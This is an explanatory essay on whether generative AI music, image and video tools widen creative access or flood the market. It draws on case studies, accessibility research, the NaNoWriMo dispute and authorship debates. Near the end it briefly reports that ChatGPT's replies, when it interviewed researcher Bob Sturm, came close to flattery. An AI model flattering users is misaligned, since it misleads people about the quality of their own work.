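# Generative AI for creators without technical skills: wider access to film, music and art, and the problem of too much content

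## The two claims and what each would have to show

A generative AI tool is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a description or an example. The user's instruction, usually a line or two of writing, is called a prompt. Companies began selling these tools to the public around 2022, and people who cannot sing, draw, edit film or write publishable prose now use them to make songs, pictures, videos and books. These people lack execution skill, the trained ability to carry out an idea.

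Supporters say that generative AI tools let more people make art. Critics say that the tools produce a content glut, in which the supply of new works grows much faster than the time and money audiences have for them, and that good work gets lost as a result. Both claims could be true, since a tool could bring millions of people into music and also make it harder for listeners to find anything worth hearing. Evidence for one claim is therefore often not evidence against the other.

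### What a user of Suno does

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a song generator that works in a web browser or on a phone. The user types a description of the song, and "A synth pop song about having fun all night" is enough, according to Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode*. A user with no idea can click a dice icon for a random prompt. The software also writes the lyrics, for example from the sample prompt "A rap song about flying dinosaurs" in Suno's *Android Create*. Users who have written their own lyrics can use Custom mode, which has separate fields for lyrics, style and title. Each press of the Create button returns two versions to choose from.

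Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, explained how the software turns a request into a song on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. If someone asks for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models write the lyrics, and the software expands "'90s hip-hop" into a fuller description of genre and style. A music model then uses both to generate the voice and instruments together. Shulman expects the first lyrics to miss what the user wanted, because the request contains so little detail, and expects the user to try again. The current models, which he announced in September 2026, also take corrections in plain language. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, gives the examples of putting a gospel choir on the chorus and changing a single word of the lyric, with the rest of the song left alone.

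Only people with the link can hear a new Suno song unless its maker sets it to public. To put it on Spotify or Apple Music, the maker downloads the file and sends it through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services. Suno announced in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that it would limit downloads from September 3. Free users would get seven in total, and paying subscribers 20 or 60 a month depending on the plan, with more for sale. The limits did not apply to playing and sharing songs inside Suno.

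Image, video and text tools work much the same way for the user, who enters a description, gets versions back, and then picks one, revises or starts over. They also allow more involved work. In a talk published as OpenAI's *Artists and AI* (2026), Eric Zhou, who studies generative AI in creative markets, described artists who redraw one detail of a generated picture or use a chain of tools to turn a still image into an animation. He said that for commercial jobs, the tool often gets a piece about 75 percent of the way and a person finishes it by hand.

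A fully AI-generated work is one whose finished form comes entirely from a tool, like the song about flying dinosaurs. An AI-assisted work is one that a person made with a tool's help on some parts, such as a songwriter's own recording with a generated bass line. Some works are hard to classify, such as a song in which Suno generates all the sound but sings a poem the user wrote.

### Four steps, and which of them got cheaper

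Making a work and getting it heard involves having an idea, executing it, choosing among versions, and reaching an audience. The tools reduce the work of execution most. In *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (WBUR, 2026), an Associated Press reporter visiting Suno's offices watched two people type "Afrobeat", "flute", "drums" and a tempo and get a usable rhythm without touching an instrument.

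Generative AI lowers the cost of testing ideas, which is different from making them easier to come up with. Zhou argues in the OpenAI talk that production costs no longer force artists to commit to one idea, so they can try odd ones. The dice button does supply an idea of sorts, though it is hard to say whose it is.

Generating more songs makes selection take longer. Ten prompts to Suno produce twenty versions, which take 70 minutes to hear at three and a half minutes each, and software can't shorten that for someone who wants to judge by ear. The work therefore shifts toward choosing. Shulman concludes that taste will matter more and skill much less, and Zhou that artists are becoming something like creative directors.

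Before generative AI, home recording on laptops, self-publishing services for e-books and video sites such as YouTube had already removed most of the cost of making a work available to the public. Sivers (2020), a musician who founded the online record store CD Baby, recalled in an interview how musicians in the mid-1990s realized that the internet let them do without a record label, and said he had come to feel the same about book publishers. Getting attention was still hard because it depends on curation, the sorting by editors, juries, recommendation software or audiences that decides which works people see. Generative AI tools therefore add works to a system in which distribution was already nearly free and curation already limited which works found an audience.

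### The case for access

Shulman put the case most bluntly in January 2025, on the podcast *The Twenty Minute VC*. He said he wanted to give everybody the joys of creating music, and that this would be a big change because "it's not really enjoyable to make music now". His reasons were that it takes time and practice, and that people need to get very good at an instrument or at production software. He thought most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". The fullest wording of his remarks is in 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don't Like Making Music*.

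Musicians took this badly, and he soon conceded that he had expressed himself poorly. A year later he was still apologizing. Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* reported that he told Billboard he wished he had chosen different words. He told the Associated Press he had meant only that getting a recording perfect takes many repetitions, not all of them fun, and added that he plays music every day for pleasure. He did not withdraw the premise that long practice keeps most people out in either interview, and the case for access needs only that premise.

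People with less at stake make the same argument. Zhou says that a lack of training and time, and rarely a lack of ideas, kept newcomers out of creative markets. Some, in Zhou's account, missed their chance early and now have families and full-time jobs. Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at the Berklee College of Music, told the WBUR reporter that AI makes some kinds of music-making possible for the first time and lets more of the people who want to make music do so. A lyricist writing in Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) had kept words in a notebook for three decades before a tool set them to music.

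Part of the case for wider access does not depend on the work finding an audience. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that 90 percent of Suno's users make something on a given day, and that they mostly do not take it anywhere else. He compares this to cooking, which people enjoy even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal. *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) describes the typical song as something like a lullaby for a child or a song for a partner, which may never be released publicly.

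The other part concerns the public, and it is more ambitious. Shulman argues that when teenagers began making beats on laptops, there was more bad music, but also more great music and new kinds of star. In the 2025 interview, which Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn't matter* (2025) covered at length, he granted that a larger supply might lower "the average value of any given piece of content" while raising the value of music to society. Economists call the first effect dilution, a fall in earnings or attention per work because works multiply faster than demand. The second is a rise in consumer surplus, the value buyers get from what is on offer beyond what they pay for it. Shulman predicts both, but dilution for makers would not prove a larger surplus for listeners.

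### The case against

Critics use "AI slop" for cheap, low-quality AI-made content produced in bulk. Britannica's definition, which IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation* quotes, adds that the person behind it seems to have made little effort. Shulman complains that people use the word without meaning anything by it. Some do, but critics also have a serious objection. They argue that art consists of decisions, such as how to sing a line or where to put the light, and that a loose prompt leaves nearly all of them to software. Zhou, who does not oppose the tools, says that leaving the choices to a model produces something generic.

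A related worry is about learning. The Stanford professor Ge Wang asks, "What if the point of art is that we actually make it?" Zhou sees a paradox in easy entry, because people usually find out what they want to express by struggling with a medium, and those who skip the struggle may never develop the judgment that selection now demands. The engineers writing for the IEEE Signal Processing Society argue, however, that training and the freedom to spend years on it were never equally available, and that dismissing AI-assisted work on principle is a kind of gatekeeping.

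Working musicians have a more direct grievance. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, told WBUR that AI companies had consumed musicians' work "in order to replace us". She is making two complaints. One is that AI-made works crowd out people who work without AI, causing them to produce less or leave the market. The other is that companies used musicians' recordings to build their models without permission or payment. The major record labels sued Suno over this in 2024, and Warner has since settled and helped develop the new models. A company could license every recording it trained on and still crowd musicians out, so the outcome in court will not settle the dispute about too much content.

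Suno has moved some way toward the critics. TechRadar's *Great music is made by people* interprets the download caps and new audio watermarks as a turn from enabling output to managing its consequences. The caps do show that bulk export had become enough of a problem for Suno to risk annoying customers. But their stated target is people who mass-produce tracks for streaming services, in some cases to collect royalties on fake plays. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* reports that this practice led one artists' coalition to call Suno a "fraud-fodder factory". Nobody in the dispute defends that practice. It is harder to say whether honest amateurs, each releasing a few songs, also make things worse for everyone else, and the caps barely address that question, since 60 downloads a month still allows 720 songs a year.

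### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI democratizes music can mean that more people make music, that more good music exists, that newcomers reach audiences, or that audiences are better off. Some of these can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Showing that more people make things requires counting people rather than songs, because one subscriber can produce thousands of songs. Counting accounts comes closer, but it groups people who had never finished a song with guitarists trying out a new tool. The relevant figure is how many people made something they would not have made otherwise, and even that assumes that writing a prompt is a way of making something.

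Whether more good works exist depends on the top of the range, and the typical work can mislead. If 1,000 new songs come out in a month and 5 percent are good, there are 50 good songs. If AI tools then raise the number to 10,000 and 1 percent are good, there are 100. Average quality, meaning how good the typical new work is, has dropped, and a listener choosing at random now finds a good song one time in a hundred instead of one in twenty. Rank quality, meaning how good the work at a given rank is, has risen, because the 100th best song of the month is now good and before it was not. Critics who sample the new songs and supporters who point to the best of them would both be accurate. The number of good songs can also fall. If crowding out cut the good songs made without AI from 50 to 10 and the tools added only 30, listeners would have 40 good songs instead of 50. So a list of impressive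 AI-made works cannot settle this claim without some estimate of what would have existed without the tools.

To show that newcomers are reaching audiences, researchers need data on listening, sales and income, broken down by whether the maker had an audience before. Upload figures measure only supply. Researchers also have to remove fake plays from play counts and identify which works are AI-made. Where makers do not disclose AI use, this requires AI detection software, which estimates, with some error, whether a text, image or recording was made by AI. Even if newcomers clearly gain listeners, those listeners might have moved from other musicians.

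The claim about audiences is the hardest to test because it concerns consumer surplus, which can't be observed directly. Economists infer it from the choices people make at different prices, or from experiments. A good estimate would take the value of the new works people enjoy and subtract the time they spend searching and the value of the works lost because some musicians gave up. Audiences might also gain without any contribution from newcomers, if established professionals used the tools to make better records.

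### Three ways to measure quality

All of this depends on what "good" means. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he had made two songs with his five-year-old that practically nobody would want to hear but that meant a great deal to him. Those songs would rank near the bottom by play count, and a jury of record producers would probably rate them poorly, but their makers would rate them highly.

Use means streams, sales, downloads or time spent. These measures record what large numbers of people do, but they also reflect price, promotion and placement. A good song can go unplayed if recommendation systems never offer it.

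Ratings record what people say they like, through stars, votes or a choice between two versions in a test. They can cover works that nobody has promoted, but they depend on who is asked and what those people know, such as whether a machine made the song. They can also predict use poorly. Shulman says that Suno can measure a 10 or 15 percent preference for one model over another and then find that it does little to predict how much users like the model after release. Toolmakers also use their own metrics. Suno advertised its new models as better on every metric it had ever measured, but the gains it named were in speed, audio fidelity and control, which don't measure whether the songs are good.

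Expert judgment means editors, critics, teachers or juries assessing work against the standards of their field. Experts can notice what casual audiences miss, such as a borrowed melody or a picture that looks new only to someone who has seen few others. But they are few and slow, they disagree with one another, and they earned their standing through the long training that the tools let others skip. A panel that marks down AI-made work may be responding to a real weakness or protecting its profession, and it can be tested by having it judge without knowing which works were made with AI.

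## Case reports: people who made work they could not have made before

The most direct evidence for wider access comes from people who used a generative AI tool to make something they could not have made without it. Journalists have told many of these stories but tend to leave out what the person could do beforehand. It therefore helps to ask the same questions about every case: what the person could already do, what the tool supplied, how many attempts and choices the work took, who saw or heard it, and what it earned.

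### A poet with a number one song

Telisha Jones, a poet in her early thirties, owns a design studio in Olive Branch, Mississippi. In 2025 she used Suno to turn her poems into R&B and gospel songs and released them under the name Xania Monet, an invented singer with an AI-generated face. Jones grew up singing in church and writes all the lyrics herself, according to People of Color in Tech's *This New R&B Star Just Inked A $3M Deal* (2025). Her manager, Romel Murphy, said about 90 percent of the lyrics draw on her own experiences, as The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* reported.

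Jones came to Suno with a body of finished writing, and she knew from childhood how at least one of her genres ought to sound. But she had no way to turn her words into a recording. A lyricist normally has to pay or persuade a composer, a singer, musicians and someone to mix the result. Suno supplied the tune, the voice, the instruments and the arrangement. Whether that makes Jones the author of the songs or only of their words is a separate question.

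Jones also received offers from record executives without performing for them. She neither appeared on screen nor sang on their Zoom call, according to Black Enterprise's *AI-Generated Artist, Xania Monet, Signs $3M Recording Deal*.

It is harder to establish how much choosing Jones did. Every request produced two versions, so she made at least one choice for every song and may have made hundreds. A count of the versions she discarded would help show whether she had a good ear or got lucky on the first try, but the coverage was mostly about charts and money.

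Xania Monet did reach the Billboard charts, but her success was narrower than the headlines suggested. Particle.news' *Kehlani Condemns $3 Million Deal for AI Act Xania Monet* gives the fullest list, for the charts of September 20, 2025. Monet entered the Emerging Artists chart at No. 25, and "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 21 on Hot Gospel Songs. "How Was I Supposed to Know" was No. 1 on R&B Digital Song Sales, No. 3 on the combined R&B and hip-hop chart, and No. 22 on Digital Song Sales overall. These sales charts count paid downloads, which few people buy any more, so a modest number of buyers can put a song at the top of a single genre. Still, most professional singers never get that far. Later that autumn, "How Was I Supposed to Know" also entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, which measures radio play, so some radio programmers had chosen to play it.

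Windpress' *AI R&B artist Xania Monet signs multimillion-dollar deal after chart surge* cites figures from Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, showing 9.8 million streams in the United States, 5.4 million of them in the latest week. At commonly quoted rates of three to five dollars per thousand streams, that total would bring in roughly $30,000 to $50,000, divided among everyone with a share in the recordings. The reported record deal was worth 60 to 100 times as much.

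That deal was with Hallwood Media, a company run by Neil Jacobson, a former executive at the label Interscope. Most reports, citing Billboard, put its value at $3 million. Windpress says only that the deal was worth several million dollars, and that offers had reached $3 million during the bidding. Jones clearly did well, but the $3 million is not a reliable measure of her income, because the headline value of a record deal often includes recording and marketing budgets or sums that depend on later sales.

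Because of the lawsuits against Suno, labels belonging to the major record companies mostly stayed out of the bidding, though Windpress reports that one major did bid. Kehlani, an established R&B singer, attacked the deal on TikTok, saying that AI can generate whole songs without crediting the music it was trained on.

More than half of Xania Monet's streams up to that point came in a single week. Presumably some of those listeners loved the songs and others were curious about a singer who did not exist. Listening figures from a year later would help separate the two groups, and would be better evidence that a newcomer had found an audience than anything from the week of the chart debut.

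### One film-maker and six tools

Neural Viz is a YouTube channel of comedy shows made with AI video. Its best-known series, *Unanswered Oddities*, is a mock documentary set long after humans have died out. Toad-like creatures called glurons study what humans left behind and get nearly all of it wrong. In one episode they explain exercise as an attempt to transform the body through "motion alchemy and strain worship".

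In March 2025 the four hosts of the podcast Now for Something Completely Machinima devoted an episode to the channel. Machinima is film-making inside video-game engines, and the hosts had done it for years, so they knew what it costs one person to make an animated film. Ricky Grove pieced the method together from comments that the maker had left online:

1. He writes the script.
2. He designs each character as a still picture in Midjourney, an image generator.
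3. He acts every part himself and records the lines. ElevenLabs, a voice tool, then changes the sound of the voice but keeps his timing and inflection.
4. Hedra, an animation tool, combines the picture with the recording to produce a talking figure whose lips match the words.
5. For shots of places and action, he makes more stills in Midjourney and sets them moving with the video generators Luma and Runway.
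6. Udio, a song generator similar to Suno, produces the music.

Another host, Tracy Harwood, found signs that he also films himself and uses Runway to transfer his movements to a character. The jokes, performances and shot order therefore come from a person, while the tools supply the bodies, faces, scenery, voices and score.

The hosts disagreed about how much work this took. Damien Valentine thought that making creatures look like different members of one species must have taken a lot of time. Grove doubted it, because Midjourney returns four variants of every request, and any of them can become a new character. Phil Rice, who had chosen the series for discussion, said that it is difficult to match one shot to the next with AI tools and that the maker had obviously put in work to learn them. The channel started in June 2024 and had 31 videos by early March, about three or four a month.

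By then it had more than 130,000 subscribers. Harwood could find no page on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, so she guessed that the maker's sales of T-shirts and other merchandise paid for the work. Nobody on the podcast had income figures.

The hosts did not know who he was either. He is Josh Wallace Kerrigan, an experienced film-maker from Wichita Falls, Texas. According to his SXSW festival biography, *Josh Wallace Kerrigan*, his early work appeared regularly on the comedy site Funny or Die and aired on Comedy Central. In 2019 he directed and co-wrote the satirical horror feature *Keeping Company*, which Paramount's streaming service later carried. The biography does not mention the AI series.

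The same month as the podcast, the SXSW festival in Austin showed *Lurk*, a short film that Kerrigan made the usual way. He wrote, edited and co-directed it, and shared the sound design. SXSW's listing credits at least eight people, including a cinematographer, a composer and three actors. On Neural Viz, AI tools replaced the cinematographer, the composer and the rest of the cast, while Kerrigan kept doing the jobs he already knew, including writing and directing.

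Neural Viz is therefore weak evidence that people without execution skill can now make films. The podcast hosts praised the writing and comic timing most, and Kerrigan had been practicing both professionally for years. The series is much better evidence that the tools lower the barrier of money, which their supporters often treat as the same barrier as lack of skill. A trained comedy director could always have written a series about glurons, but he would have needed a budget for creature effects, and no broadcaster had any reason to give him one.

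So far, people working nearly alone have mostly made short pieces, and longer work can still take a team. The dystopian science fiction film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* comes from Zack London, an AI artist who built a following on YouTube as Gossip Goblin (Cheng, 2026, *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*). It opened in a Los Angeles theater on December 4, 2026, and generative AI made every image in it. The film took about 31 people (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'*), far fewer than the hundreds who work on a studio animation.

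### Film-makers with less behind them

Andrew Dickinson is closer to the person supporters of the tools have in mind. A former start-up investor, he wrote a pilot for *No Big Deal*, a sitcom about investors. He told Perspective Media (*Sitcom produced entirely by AI is released on YouTube*, 2026) that he had planned an ordinary television production but found it would be "slow and prohibitively expensive". ModeLabs, a British AI studio, produced the pilot instead, and it went up on YouTube in September 2026.

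Reviewers hated Dickinson's sitcom episode. Pearl (2026), in *British Sitcom Episode Is Fully AI-Generated, Sucks*, compared watching it to being asked for notes on someone's first script, and thought the plot had probably worked well as index cards on a table. This criticism is mostly about the writing, which Dickinson did himself, and the same script with human actors might have failed in the same way. But a version with human actors would have needed money from a producer or broadcaster, who would probably have asked for a rewrite or turned it down. Television's expense blocks good ideas along with bad ones, but it also forces writers to get a second opinion, which Dickinson got from reviewers after release.

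Experience does not guarantee a good result either. Pearl was just as harsh about an AI-made horror clip by Neill Blomkamp, whose science fiction film *District 9* was nominated for the Oscar for best picture.

David Triguero is building a science fiction world called Nuvagaia by himself, using podcasts, pictures, stories and video. "Without AI, NUVAGAIA would still be a folder of notes," he told the design magazine Creative Bloq in an interview, *The AI world-building experiment that's becoming a unique sci-fi franchise* (Dean, 2026). His claim illustrates the argument that AI widens access to creative work, and it may well be true, but it is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Without AI he might have found an illustrator, learned to draw, or written the notes up as a novel.

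### Deaf and blind creators

For some people, no amount of practice would have removed the barrier. Someone who has been deaf from birth can't learn to pick a soundtrack by ear. If generative AI tools help in such cases, the argument that people should simply put in the hours doesn't apply.

In *VidTune*, Fraser and colleagues (2026) watched eight video creators, three of them deaf or hard of hearing, make soundtracks with Suno. The eight had made videos for an average of 15 years, and one of the three deaf or hard-of-hearing creators already composed music. Each participant received $40 for a 90-minute Zoom session and spent 30 minutes of it generating as many tracks as they liked for a video of their own.

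One of the three, a deaf creator, said she wants music in her videos because most of her viewers can hear and she hopes to please them too. Before the study, she chose tracks by checking the lyrics, looking at which other videos had used the song, and reading comments about how it made people feel. The other two often left the choice to friends and family.

Suno removed the need to compose or search for a track, but a newly generated song has no listeners, comments or known artist to help in judging it. The same woman had asked for reggae and could not tell whether she had got it. "There's no artist or comments, so I cannot really trust this music," she said. During the sessions, the researchers answered the deaf and hard-of-hearing creators' questions about each track's genre, mood, tempo, main instruments and development, whether it suited the scene, and whether it had audible faults. The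 three made soundtracks, but they relied on a hearing person's help, roughly as they had before.

The five hearing creators had a milder version of the same trouble. They spent longer reviewing tracks than making them. One needed 40 to 90 seconds to know whether she liked a track. Another kept losing his place and replaying songs to find the one he had preferred. He also recalled a track in which a woman's voice gradually turned into a man's, a fault that someone skimming the track would have missed. Participants with musical backgrounds named genres, instruments and tempos in their prompts, while the rest described the video or the reaction they hoped for. One participant wanted to hear more styles of music but did not know how to ask for them.

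Huh and colleagues then built software, also called VidTune, that turns each generated track into a small picture showing the subject of the creator's video, with colors and brightness that follow the music's mood and energy. Twelve video creators compared it with an interface like those of existing song generators and found it more expressive and more enjoyable, and six others tried it on their own videos. Two of the deaf and hard-of-hearing creators had asked for this kind of visual help, though one warned that abstract pictures might confuse someone who is choosing music rather than enjoying it. A hearing user can also play the track to check whether the picture is misleading, but a deaf user who relies on the picture instead of a friend's judgment can't.

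Blind people who make images face the same difficulty. In earlier work, Mina Huh, Yi-Hao Peng and Amy Pavel tested a system called GenAssist with 12 blind and low-vision creators in 2023. Before image generators, such creators often limited the kinds of pictures they made or relied on a sighted helper. An image generator could give them a picture from a sentence, but no way of knowing what was in it. In GenAssist, a language model writes questions about the pictures, such as whether the dog in the prompt is there. A second model answers them from the pictures, and the language model then summarizes how the candidates differ. Participants found it easier to choose between pictures. They could also check a picture against their own prompt if the answers were right, but they could not check the answers themselves.

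These small studies of volunteers don't measure how many disabled people use such tools or keep using them. The tools carried out the work, but participants still found it hard to make choices about it, because judging a soundtrack or a picture depends on the sense the person lacks.

### The NaNoWriMo dispute

The American charity NaNoWriMo (National Novel Writing Month) challenged people to write 50,000 words of a novel every November. In September 2024 it published a statement that it would neither endorse nor condemn any way of writing, including the use of AI. It also described the "categorical condemnation" of AI as having "classist and ableist undertones" (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). Many disabled writers were furious at this use of disability in the argument over AI.

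NaNoWriMo's reasons were that some writers can't afford to hire an editor and that some people's brains need outside help to reach certain goals. It rejected the idea that every writer should be able to do every part of the job alone, and added that writers do not have equal access to the publishing industry.

The novelist Daniel José Older quickly resigned from NaNoWriMo's board of writers over the statement, and Ellipsus, a writing-software company, withdrew its sponsorship. Disabled writers answered on social media that they had been writing books without AI all along. Some found the statement ableist because it implied that disabled people can't be creative without AI. Others resented being used as cover for a technology that AI companies had built from writers' books without permission. NaNoWriMo soon added to its statement that some uses of AI troubled it and conflicted with its values,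 but it still objected to condemning AI altogether. It closed in 2025, citing financial problems.

Some disabled writers do need help, as that statement claimed, and hardly anyone disputed it. But it does not follow that people who oppose generative AI are prejudiced. Their main objections are to unlicensed training and the threat to writers' income, which have nothing to do with who uses the technology. Many writers also distinguish between tools that help a person get words down, such as dictation software and spelling checkers, and tools that come up with the words.

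That distinction works for most people but badly for a few. A person whose stroke has damaged their speech may have a whole story in mind but be able to produce only fragments of sentences. Software that turns those fragments into prose is both an aid and a text generator, so a rule against all generated text would shut that person out, even if unintentionally. The disabled writers who objected in 2024 were right that they did not need the tools, but they could not speak for people who do, and NaNoWriMo had not shown that it spoke for those people either. A contest or publisher can make individual exceptions, as exam boards do with extra time, without treating opposition to AI as prejudice.

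### How often it happens

Jones's case shows that a poet who does not perform can get a song onto a Billboard chart, but not how likely that is. Suno had more than 25 million users when Huh and colleagues ran their study. Even if a thousand of them had done as well as Jones, that would be fewer than one in 25,000, and there is no sign that nearly that many have.

The cases that reach the public are also an unrepresentative sample. Defending Neural Viz on the machinima podcast, Phil Rice conceded that plenty of people type a few words into a generator and accept whatever comes out, but said nobody talks about those videos or watches them. That also describes how most failures go unnoticed. *No Big Deal* was a failure that did get reviews, but only because a sitcom made entirely with AI was a novelty in September 2026. Once such sitcoms are common, Gizmodo will not review the bad ones. Abandoned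 songs, half-finished films and people who tried a tool for a weekend and stopped get no coverage.

The eight creators in the VidTune study are more informative on this point than Jones or Kerrigan because the researchers recruited them before anyone knew how their soundtracks would turn out. The study therefore recorded ordinary difficulties: first attempts rarely satisfied anyone, the software did not reliably follow long prompts, and favorites got lost among tracks that were all called "Untitled". But eight experienced video creators are a poor guide to the general public. To find out how many beginners finish nothing, researchers would need to enroll several hundred before they start, give the tools to a random half, and follow everyone for a year.

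## Whether prompting counts as making

MusicRadar's *Nothing and no one on Earth will ever be able to justify* reported that when Telisha Jones signed her record deal, the singer Kehlani complained that "the person is doing none of the work". Jones's manager, Romel Murphy, answered that the heart of Xania Monet's music lay in Jones's lyrics, according to Songfacts' *Xania Monet*. If Kehlani is right, Jones and most people who use Suno are closer to customers than musicians, and the claim that AI lets more people make art is mostly wrong.

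Kehlani and Murphy were talking about different work. Kehlani is a professional singer, and Jones neither sang nor wrote the tune. Murphy meant the lyrics, and a lyricist counts as one of a song's writers without having to sing it. Kehlani's "none" is therefore wrong about the lyrics but roughly right about the rest, apart from Jones's prompts and her choices among the results. MusicRadar wondered whether Kehlani also objects to Gorillaz, a cartoon band, but her main complaint was not about invented performers, and Damon Albarn writes and sings for Gorillaz.

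### Chiang's argument from choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the critics' best-known argument in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a *New Yorker* essay of August 2024. He described art as the result of making many choices. The writer of a 10,000-word story chooses every word. Someone who asks for that story in a 20-word prompt makes very few of those choices and leaves the rest to the software.

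Chiang developed the point in an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He calls art a concentrated form of intention, which generative AI tools dilute by turning small inputs into big outputs. He says Photoshop gives an artist many separate controls whose effects an experienced user can predict, while a short text prompt offers little control and its effects are hard to predict.

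Chiang does not object to writers using machines or chance as a source of suggestions. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, and Chiang accepts this because Dick wrote the novel himself. Chiang would accept generative AI in the same role, but he rejects the claim to have written a book after only describing it. He imagines a kiosk where a customer describes a plot and a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the customer would be a plagiarist, even if every book in the library were out of copyright.

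Chiang's kiosk analogy is less convincing than his argument about choices. He concedes that language models may not return text that close to an existing book, but thinks this makes no ethical difference. It makes some difference, because if the text doesn't come from any single author's book, the customer is more like someone who hired a ghostwriter, and the fault is in claiming to have written the result.

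Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, rightly objects that "a lot of choices" is a vague definition. A haiku has only about a dozen words, but the poet chose all of them, so Chiang's argument works better if it concerns the share of the choices that a person made. By that standard, Jones has a strong claim to have made the words, since she gave Suno whole poems, but a weak claim to have made the sound.

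### Cameras, selection and revision

The usual reply to Chiang is that photography also produces a whole picture at the press of a button. In 1884 a lithography company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde told the US Supreme Court that photographs were the product of a machine and had no human author. The Court disagreed, because the photographer had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies and drawn out the expression. So a person can be the author of something a machine executed. But the Court relied on the photographer's control over what stood in front of the lens. Someone who prompts for a man in a velvet jacket has chosen the jacket, but the software determines how it hangs. Holiday snapshots are a harder case for Chiang, since they involve few choices and US copyright covers nearly all of them, though he could answer that most of them are not art either.

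Another reply is that users choose among hundreds of outputs. A rough measure of how much this choosing settles is the number of yes-or-no questions it answers. Picking one song out of 1,000 answers about ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Writing a 300-word lyric answers 300, even if the writer hesitates between only two candidates for each word. This measure ignores how much each choice matters, and a good picture editor can do a lot with one decision. Still, it suggests that selecting from a large pile adds less than the hours spent on it would imply.

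Selection adds more when each choice builds on the one before. A user who picks one of four openings, then one of four continuations, and so on for twenty rounds, hears 80 clips and makes choices equivalent to answering 40 yes-or-no questions. Picking the best of 80 unrelated songs is equivalent to answering about six.

A long session of revision can consist of generating new pictures to choose from or of building up a single picture. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made in Midjourney after, by his own account, at least 624 prompts and revisions. He was mostly generating new pictures if each prompt made Midjourney start afresh, but he was building one if he kept what he liked and changed the rest.

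Editing tools make the second way of working easier. Midjourney lets a user select part of a picture and regenerate only that part, for example to turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. Suno similarly lets a user change a single word of a song's lyrics. These tools partly meet Chiang's test, which is whether the user has many controls with predictable effects. They also complicate the case for access, because the more decisions users make, the more time and judgment they need. Chiang points out that nobody masters an electric guitar faster than an acoustic one.

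Film may be an exception to part of Chiang's case. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), a Q&A published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he said he could hardly imagine AI helping writers do good work, because writing needs only pencil and paper, whereas a film-maker's budget limits what is possible. The maker of Neural Viz was limited by budget in this way.

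### Sturm's two albums

In *I made this (sort of)* (2025), Bob Sturm, a music technology researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reflects on his experience of making two albums that he released in late 2024. For *Music from the Spam Folder*, he pasted junk mail into Suno and Udio as lyrics, added a description of the music, kept the results he liked and edited them in audio software. That album took from May to November, while *A Difficult Christmas* took a few days. Sturm had found that Udio could not produce anything that sounded unpracticed, so the second album opens with Udio's failed attempts to imitate a beginner on the violin, followed by ten tracks of Sturm playing the violin without any practice.

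He distinguishes four ways of making music with these tools and judges his claim to authorship separately for each:

| What the user does | How Sturm sees the user |
|---|---|
| Writes a prompt | Like a diner who orders a meal, and no more a chef than that |
| Curates: chooses, extends and compiles outputs | An editor, or someone making a mixtape |
| Performs the generated music, or composes from it | One of the authors |
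| Remixes or samples it | Possibly an author, depending on how far the material changes |

In his view, cleaning up the sound of a generated track does not count. The tracks on his own album fall in different parts of the table. He presented some almost as they came out, but built "Peace is the Way" from pieces of 15 generated recordings.

Sturm felt like a fraud about the parts of the album he liked best. On one track the narrator starts reciting a poem that was not in Sturm's prompt, then sings to what sounds like a live audience. Sturm found this touching but could not claim to have thought of it. He concluded that most of the album came from the "patience, skill and vision" of Suno and Udio. He suspects that anyone following his steps would get similar results, and notes that somebody could test this. He did feel comfortable claiming authorship of a series of music videos, for which he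 manually cut and synchronized existing footage to generated versions of hit songs.

Sturm's account also bears on another of Chiang's arguments, that a picture could not move us deeply if we knew a machine would make another at every press of a button. Sturm wrote a lyric about a widower cycling to his wife's funeral and had Udio set it six times, stanza by stanza. In a setting for choir, the line about holding their baby boy came out suddenly soft, and the first time he heard it he was "extremely moved", though he knew how easily Udio could make another. Having written the words himself may have contributed to his reaction.

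Sturm is only one user, and not a typical one. He could already compose and edit audio, and he could be candid because he does not depend on music for his living. He also had ChatGPT interview him for the paper and found its replies close to flattery, though his judgments of himself are harsher than flattery would explain.

### What US copyright covers

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone do not make the user an author, because copyright protects the expression of ideas and a prompt conveys only the idea. The Office's view matters because American owners must register a work with it before they can sue over copying.

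To decide whether prompting makes someone an author, the US Copyright Office relied partly on cases about commissions. A charity that orders a sculpture and gives the sculptor detailed suggestions does not become a co-author. But a man who directed a printer in exact detail to produce his maps was their author, because the printer only carried out his instructions. To show that AI tools do more than follow instructions mechanically, the Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt of more than 40 words for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The picture left out the detailed wood specified in the prompt and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

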